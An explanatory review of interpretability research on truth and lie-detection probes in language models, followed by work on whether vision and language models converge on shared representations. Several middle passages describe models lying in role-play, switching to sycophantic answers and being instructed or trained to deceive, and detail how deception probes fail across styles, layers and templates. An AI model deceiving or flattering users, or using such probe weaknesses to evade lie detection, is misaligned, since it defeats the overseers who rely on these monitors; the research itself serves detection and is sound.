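If t_P is longer than t_G, true statements separate from false ones in opposite directions for plain and negated statements, and a probe trained on plain statements gets negated ones backwards. If the lengths are equal, the two directions are at right angles. If t_G is longer, they partly agree. This accounts for Marks and Tegmark's finding that, in the 13-billion-parameter model, city statements and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, at right angles in later layers, and in the same direction in layers after that.

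The two-dimensional account may describe only one stage of processing. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) measured both directions in every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction t_P explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction t_G about 10%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and his co-authors had studied in Llama 3 8B, each explained about a third. In later layers, t_G explained more than t_P. A model can thus represent the truth of plain and negated statements almost separately in its early layers and merge the two representations in later ones. Probing only an early layer would suggest that the model has no single representation of truth.

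### New topics, German and lies told in character

Bürger and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on Llama 3 8B's activations for the same simple statements. One test used a topic left out of training. The other used short role-play scenarios, such as one in which an estate agent who needs to sell a house with hidden termites tells the buyer that there are no pests. They sorted the model's replies by hand and kept 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful answers.

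| Probe | New topics | Role-play replies |
|---|---|---|
| General truth direction plus a correction for negation | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Difference between averages | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels | 84.8% | 73% |

All four probes had access to the same activations, so logistic regression's drop to 79% on the role-play replies is due to the probe rather than the model. A better probe could still read the truth from those activations. The representation was also similar in models from several families with up to 27 billion parameters.

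The best probe was trained entirely on English statements but was only a few percentage points less accurate on German ones. This fits the evidence for shared concepts across languages, but the translations covered just the first 50 statements on each topic. German is also closely related to English, so Swahili or Korean would be a harder test.

Results for other forms of statement were mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, a 2025 study, found that probes for Llama 3.1 8B transferred to statements joined by "and" and to those joined by "or", though less well to "or" statements on several topics. Poulis and colleagues describe the probes' transfer to question-answering benchmarks as weaker.

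### Signals that stay within one kind of task

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Bürger and his co-authors. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was right, using ten datasets that included trivia, mathematics, film reviews and common-sense reasoning. They scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5, and ranking every pair the wrong way round scores 0.

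The probes did well within the dataset they were trained on, scoring 0.85 on trivia and 0.92 on mathematics for one version of Mistral 7B. Most also scored above 0.5 on datasets they hadn't seen, but they rarely did better than a simple measure of how confident the model was in the words of its answer. They beat that measure mainly when the training and test tasks needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and her co-authors conclude that models have several distinct notions of truth, each tied to a skill.

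Their results don't directly contradict those of Bürger and colleagues, because the probes predicted different things. Bürger and colleagues' probes predicted whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" was true, while the others predicted whether a model had just answered correctly, which depends partly on how hard the question was. A probe trained on trivia could learn to recognise obscure people, which would help it predict mistakes on other trivia but not on film reviews. Both groups worked mostly with models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, so model size doesn't explain the difference.

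Poulis and colleagues also used statements, but made them harder to check. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on single sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", scored 0.96 on statements about cities, and 1.0 when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct. This is good evidence that arithmetic and geography share a direction. Transfer failed when the model had to count. A probe trained on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" scored 0.57 on similar statements with five cities, while a probe trained on five-city statements scored 0.82.

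This failure may be partly due to the model not having worked out whether the statement was true. On sums with three operations, even a probe trained on those sums scored only 0.59 with one of the prompts. A model can't represent whether a sum is correct if it hasn't solved it, so a probe's failure on such sums isn't evidence about how many representations of truth the model has.

Asking about correctness also changed the direction itself. For simple city statements, the direction found with the question in the prompt was nearly perpendicular to the one found without it, although different wordings of the question gave very similar directions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, a 2025 comparison of error probes in three models, also concludes from such angles that truth has no universal code. It reports a correlation of 0.59 between how similar two probes are and how well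 they transfer.

Angles between probes can mislead, however, because most directions in activation space hardly vary. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, therefore weight each direction by how much the test data vary along it:

similarity = w_A · Σw_B / √[(w_A · Σw_A) × (w_B · Σw_B)],

where w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose the weights are (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. But if the first component has a variance of 1 and the second only 0.01, the weighted similarity is 0.91/1.09, or 0.83, and the probes usually agree.

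In Llama 3.3 70B, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The close fit is partly expected, because the measure is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Still, it shows that two probes can detect much the same thing even when the angle between them is wide.

### Why does a probe fail to transfer?

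When a truth probe trained on one dataset fails on another, the model may have several truth-like concepts, it may have one that the probe captured badly, or the probe may have learned something else that correlated with truth in its training data.

The best evidence that models have several concepts of truth comes from cases where different meanings of "true" give different answers. Ying and colleagues tested statements true by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction and in ethics. Probes trained on any one of these five types worked well on the others but failed on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To produce those lies, the researchers asked a science question, then repeated it with a biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred another answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But the model might switch because the user's claimed expertise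 changes its estimate of which answer is right. A probe that scored the new answer as true would then be tracking that estimate correctly.

Role-play raises the same problem. A model playing a flat-earther may represent "the Earth is flat" as true in the story and false outside it. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a lie as anything that contradicts what the model says as its ordinary assistant self. They collected 8,916 answers from three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, some given as an assistant and some in character as one of 15 people with false beliefs. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed, particularly when both the true and the false answer followed the same role-play instructions. They also cite Lampinen and co-authors, who found that truth representations can change substantially during a conversation.

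A truth probe can fail even when the model still has the information. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that probes trained on word definitions transferred better than probes trained on city locations, which are much less varied. In 2024, Liu and co-authors had found that accuracy dropped by about 25% when a probe trained on one dataset was tested on another, but that training on more than 40 datasets largely solved this. *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a 2026 paper on models trained to deceive, describes a case where one probe failed although a linear probe could still recover the truth from the model's activations.

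Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all their domains together, including sycophantic lies, and it did well on every one. They infer that the model has a general truth direction. Their result doesn't establish this, because a probe can add up several separate directions, just as one probe could read the separate counters for apples and bricks. They acknowledge this possibility, and their steering experiment in Llama 3.1 8B supports it a little. On average, directions for single domains raised the odds of a right answer over a wrong one by about 5%, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. A better test for a general direction would train a probe without one type of lie and check whether it still detects that type.

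Other probes learned something that usually accompanies truth instead of truth itself. Von Klinski and colleagues built three sets of examples in which truth conflicts with likelihood, with the belief of the character the model is playing, or with obedience to instructions. In an example from the last set, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the rule about brackets, while the false one, "[11]", follows it. Every earlier probe failed on at least one set. A new probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions, passed on all three.

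A probe trained to detect lies can instead learn the instruction to lie or a template the lies share. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), Sachin Kumar told Gemma 3 models to answer honestly or falsely. In 29 to 41% of the supposedly deceptive cases, the model may have given the right answer anyway. The probe flagged these cases as reliably as real lies, so it was detecting the prompt. *Rift*, a 2026 paper on a small Qwen model, reports that a probe trained on lies about geography detected every lie about science and history, but warns that the probe may have learned a template the lies shared.

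### Do later tests show an effect of size?

The comparison by Ying and colleagues suggests that further training can matter more than size. They trained probes on four of their types of truth and tested them on sycophantic lies. In base models, which have only learned to predict text, the AUROC was 0.74 with both 8 and 70 billion parameters. In the chat versions, it was 0.59 for the smaller model and 0.62 for the larger. The training that turns a base model into a chatbot had moved sycophantic answers away from the other types of truth, and this effect was only slightly weaker in the larger model.

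Sachin Kumar tested transfer between three kinds of instructed deception in Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The average AUROC over the six pairs in his main results was 0.53, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.42, respectively. He concludes that types of deception become more separate as models grow. The evidence is weak because the AUROC falls only in the largest model, and because a second analysis in the paper gives different averages for the same comparisons (0.71 at 12 billion parameters and 0.60 at 27 billion).

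His results for style show how much such comparisons can depend on technical choices. When the 27-billion-parameter model wrote in styles such as those of a pirate, a poet or a robot, the average score of a probe at one layer fell to 0.49. A probe at another layer, trained on the same plain examples, averaged about 0.92. Adding four of the styles to the second probe's training data raised its score on four new styles to 0.98. A researcher who tested only the first layer would have reported that larger models entangle deception with style.

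Longer training could also help unify a model's representation of truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false, so the truth of the earlier text helped predict what came next. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps and only much later learned to separate true from false along a line. Researchers could test whether large models do the same by measuring t_G and t_P in checkpoints of one model. If training unifies truth, t_G should grow relative to t_P, and plain and negated statements should come to share a direction in earlier layers.

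## Does the growing similarity between models show that concepts are being unified?

The best-known argument that scale improves representations compares separate models, not contexts within one model. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which says that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. A photograph of a storm and a sentence about it are like two shadows of the same event. According to the hypothesis, networks that learn enough from either photographs or sentences will represent such events in much the same way.

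### Counting shared neighbours

A vision model and a language model have different neurons and take different inputs, so their activations can't be compared number by number. Huh and colleagues instead compare which items each model treats as similar. They give pictures to the vision model and the matching captions to the language model, then list each item's k nearest neighbours in each. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is

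score = average of [ neighbours that appear on both lists / k ].

A small example uses four captioned pictures, of a cat, a dog, a car and a lorry, with k = 1. In the vision model, the cat and the dog are each other's nearest neighbours, and so are the car and the lorry. The language model gives the same neighbours, except that the car's caption is closest to the dog's, perhaps because both mention a park. The nearest neighbours match for three of the four items, so the score is 0.75. With n items, unrelated models would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.33 here.

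### Why might pictures and text lead to the same neighbours?

Besides the three pressures towards convergence, Huh and colleagues give a mathematical argument for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. The best it can do is to give them a similarity of

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ],

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is how often they occur together. If bread and butter each appear 5% of the time and appear together 1% of the time, the ratio is 0.01/0.0025, or 4, and its logarithm is about 1.4. Now suppose every event has exactly one picture and exactly one caption. The pictures of bread and butter then occur together exactly as often as the captions do, so a network trained on pictures and a network trained on captions will both arrive at 1.4.

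Real pictures and captions correspond only partly. A caption leaves out most of what a picture shows, and some ideas, such as a belief in freedom of speech, are hard to show in a picture. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect models to agree only to the extent that their inputs carry the same information.

The argument also fixes only the similarities within each kind of data. It doesn't imply that "bread" in a picture and "bread" in a caption must have the same direction. One network could therefore learn the right similarities among pictures and among captions and still keep two copies of every concept.

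### The first measurements

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models using 1,000 photographs of places. For each photograph, they found the ten others that each model represented most similarly. Two models counted as more alike if they shared more of these neighbours. They also tested each model on 19 classification tasks. A model passed a task if a simple classifier trained on its activations did at least 80% as well as the best of the 78. Models that passed more tasks were more alike than models that passed few.

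This doesn't isolate the effect of scale. Sixty-one of the 78 models were ResNets, a standard type of vision network, in only two sizes. Most of these differed in their training pictures, many of which were artificial. A network trained on artificial pictures may be worse at recognising photographs and also have different representations from the others, whatever its size.

Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, using the best-matching pair of layers for each pair of models. Agreement rose as the language models got better at predicting text, and also as the vision models improved. But the highest score was only 0.16, meaning that a picture and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.1 neighbours by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score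 of 1 is noise or a real difference.

They chose this score after CKA showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They argued that CKA also depends on how similarly a model represents unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That is a fair reason, but a trend that depends so much on the measure needs checking.

### Neighbours, but not distances

Gröger and colleagues tested this convergence on 204 pairs of vision and language models, using their correction for chance. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. The models also didn't agree on how far apart neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker version, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, in which models converge on which items are close to each other.

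They describe this as local agreement without global agreement. You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that the two measures also differ because the neighbour score depends only on which items are related, while CKA depends on how strongly they are related. They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they link all the items into one network with the shortest possible total length, called a minimum spanning tree, and count the links that two models' trees share. On the same 204 pairs, this score was always above chance and generally rose with model size.

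The new measure is less global than it sounds, because at least half of the links in any minimum spanning tree join nearest neighbours. The tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and one link can do this for at most two items. So it isn't surprising that the two scores had a correlation of 0.97, and this is only modest evidence that models agree on anything larger than neighbourhoods.

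The results for distance are more informative. You and colleagues gave each shared neighbour or link a weight of

w = exp( −|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ ),

where d₁ and d₂ are the distances in the two models and τ sets how strict the comparison is. If the distances differ by 10%, w is 0.91 when τ is 1, and 0.39 when τ is 0.1. A stricter comparison must lower the scores, so the drop itself means little. But the tendency of larger models to score higher also faded as the comparison became stricter. Larger models seem to agree more about which things are similar, but not much more about how similar they are.

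### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

In a set of only 1,024 pictures, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. The closest picture to a sports car might be a bus, because there is no other car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with many more pictures. Vision and language models could then find different but sensible neighbours. A vision model could find another car photographed from the same angle, while a language model could find a caption about the same make of car.

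They compared DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, with a 3-billion-parameter language model. This table gives the mutual nearest-neighbour scores:

| Neighbours counted | 1,024 pictures | 15 million pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

A score of 0.008 means that a picture and its caption share one neighbour out of ten in only about one case in twelve or thirteen. That is still far above chance. But pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets, so the measure can detect agreement among millions of pictures when it exists.

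With a million pictures and ten neighbours, better language models no longer had an advantage. The advantage returned when Koepke and colleagues instead counted the nearest 1% of items (10,000 neighbours), about the same share as the original test's ten out of 1,024. They conclude that both the original test and the neighbour agreement that remained after Gröger and colleagues' correction reflected agreement about broad categories.

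The scores probably understate how much the models have in common, since captions collected from the web are often short or vague. Koepke and colleagues therefore used labelled photographs with generated captions of up to 500 words. Longer captions increased the agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Measured by RSA, agreement between vision and language models then reached 51 to 58% of the agreement among vision models.

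However, one result doesn't fit the conclusion that models share coarse structure but not fine structure. The figure was 77 to 85% for pictures within a single category, such as one breed of dog, and about 84% for the categories themselves (0.79 compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models). By this measure, the models fall short by a similar proportion at both levels. Agreement clearly drops among millions of web pictures, but it is less clear how much of the drop comes from fine detail.

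Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including many released since the original study. If representations converge as models improve, the newer models should agree more with DINOv2. They did to some extent when ability was measured by text prediction or everyday common sense. When it was measured by science questions, mathematics, general knowledge or logic, the newer models fell below the earlier trend, and agreement levelled off. This also happened in models trained only to predict text, so the later training that turns a model into a chatbot doesn't explain it. A model can apparently get much better at reasoning without its representations of captions becoming more like a vision model's representations of pictures.

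### What makes separately trained models alike?

Training on similar data could make models alike long before they perform well. Kapoor and colleagues found that vision networks were already similar after one pass through the training data, when they hadn't yet solved the task. They argue that this counts against the idea that networks become similar because few representations can solve a hard task. The regularities of photographs and the design of the networks seem to matter more. The researchers also warn that their measures may miss small changes later in training that matter for the task.

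They also compared individual neurons. When they matched the neurons of two networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training pictures, many neurons had a close partner in the other network. The match generally got worse when they randomly rotated one network's activations first. In one network, the scores for different layers ranged from 0.29 to 0.80 before the rotation and from 0.17 to 0.56 after it. So these networks had learned similar neurons as well as similar patterns of activity. This was true of convolutional networks, an older design that scans a picture with small filters, but not of vision transformers. A vision transformer's individual neurons are therefore less likely to correspond to anything in another network.

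Kapoor and colleagues then tested the networks on 17 kinds of altered picture, including sketches, silhouettes and photographs with the wrong texture. The early layers of any two networks stayed about as similar as before, but the later layers became less alike. If the two had a concept of *dog* that didn't depend on the form of the picture, their agreement about photographs of dogs should have carried over to sketches. But the networks were also worst at recognising the kinds of picture on which they diverged, so they may have had no useful representation of a sketched dog, rather than one separate from their representation of a photographed dog.

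### Two models can be alike and both fractured

Suppose a model places photographs of a cat, a dog and a car at (4, 0), (5, 0) and (7, 0), and drawings of the same things at (0, 4), (0, 5) and (0, 7). The photographed cat is 1 unit from the photographed dog but 5.7 units from the drawn cat. Every item's nearest neighbour is in the same form, photograph or drawing, and the two representations of *cat* are at right angles.

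A second model does the same with the axes swapped. It has the same neighbours and distances as the first, so their mutual nearest-neighbour score and CKA are both 1, the maximum, even though both models are fractured.

Models could also have a single representation of each concept without being similar to each other. If one model places whales near fish and another places them near cows, each could still have a single representation of *whale*.

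The neighbour score compares two models, but a small change would make it measure unity within one. Researchers would give a single model photographs and drawings of many things and count how often a photograph's nearest neighbour is the drawing of the same thing. This would happen every time in a model with one representation of each thing, and it never happens in the example. None of the studies of convergence described above reports this count for models of different sizes.

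Strong convergence between models could still be indirect evidence against duplicate representations of a concept, but only those caused by random starting weights. Separately trained networks would have different duplicates of this kind, so having many would reduce their agreement. The duplicates that Kumar and colleagues describe, such as a version of arithmetic that works only for calculus, come from the training data, and models trained on much the same web text could all develop the same ones. The measured agreement between vision and language models is too weak to rule out either kind.

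Experiments that join two models address the question more directly. Huh and colleagues cite Merullo and co-authors, who connected a vision model to a language model by training a single linear map between them. The combined system could describe pictures and answer questions about them, which suggests that the parts of the language model that process text about cats can also use information from a picture of one. Still, the map was trained to translate pictures into something the language model could use, so the experiment shows that the two representations are compatible but doesn't establish that they were already the same.

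### Photographs, drawings and names inside one model

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match pictures with their captions. That year, Goh and co-authors reported that some of its neurons respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written text. One neuron responds to Spider-Man in costume, to comic-book drawings of him and to the word "spider". The researchers compared such neurons to human brain cells that respond both to photographs of a famous person and to the person's written name.

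This is direct evidence for the likeness claim in a single model, which similarity between models can't provide. It is weaker evidence for the mechanism claim, because separate detectors for faces, drawings and letters could all activate the same late neuron. CLIP also had unusual help from its training, which explicitly rewarded it for matching pictures with words. Representing a thing and its name alike also makes it harder to tell which of the two is in a picture. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

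A model can also fail to represent differences that matter. Feather and co-authors (2023) tested this with model metamers, which are different inputs that produce nearly the same activations at a chosen stage of a model. To make one, they started from noise and adjusted it until the activations matched those for a natural picture or sound. Metamers for the late stages were often unrecognisable to people. In the terms of the apples and bricks example, such a model is invariant to changes that should alter its activations, so it lacks selectivity.

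The metamers that people couldn't recognise were usually also hard for other models to recognise. Each model therefore seems to have some invariances of its own. Comparing models on natural pictures would not reveal these, because they show up only on pictures that no camera would produce.

Larger vision models don't necessarily have neurons that are easier to understand. Zimmermann and co-authors (2023) showed people pictures that strongly activated a unit in a network and pictures that didn't, then asked them to predict which of two new pictures would activate it more. Across nine models, units were no easier to predict in larger models or in models trained on more data. None of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet, from 2014. This is evidence against the idea that abstractions become clearer with scale, at least for single units. It is weaker evidence on whether concepts are being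 unified, because a clear representation can be spread over many units, and an easily understood unit can be one of several duplicates.

More recent work has looked at whole patterns of activity. In *SEMASIA*, Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) collected activations from about 1,700 vision models on eight sets of pictures. For one model with about a billion parameters, they mapped the pictures from seven of the sets in two dimensions. Flowers from two sets landed in the same region, and so did large mammals and vehicles from three. But each set also formed its own cluster, so the source of a picture still affected its representation. The map is only an illustration, because reducing about 2,000 dimensions to two distorts the distances. The sets that overlap in subject also differ mainly in features like resolution and framing, a much smaller change than from a photograph to a drawing.

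Pandolfo and colleagues also compared smaller and larger versions of the same designs. The larger models' activity was spread over more directions, and simple classifiers trained on that activity were more accurate. The extra directions might reflect finer distinctions between things, or more separate versions of the same thing. To tell which, one would have to check whether they separate different objects or different pictures of the same object.
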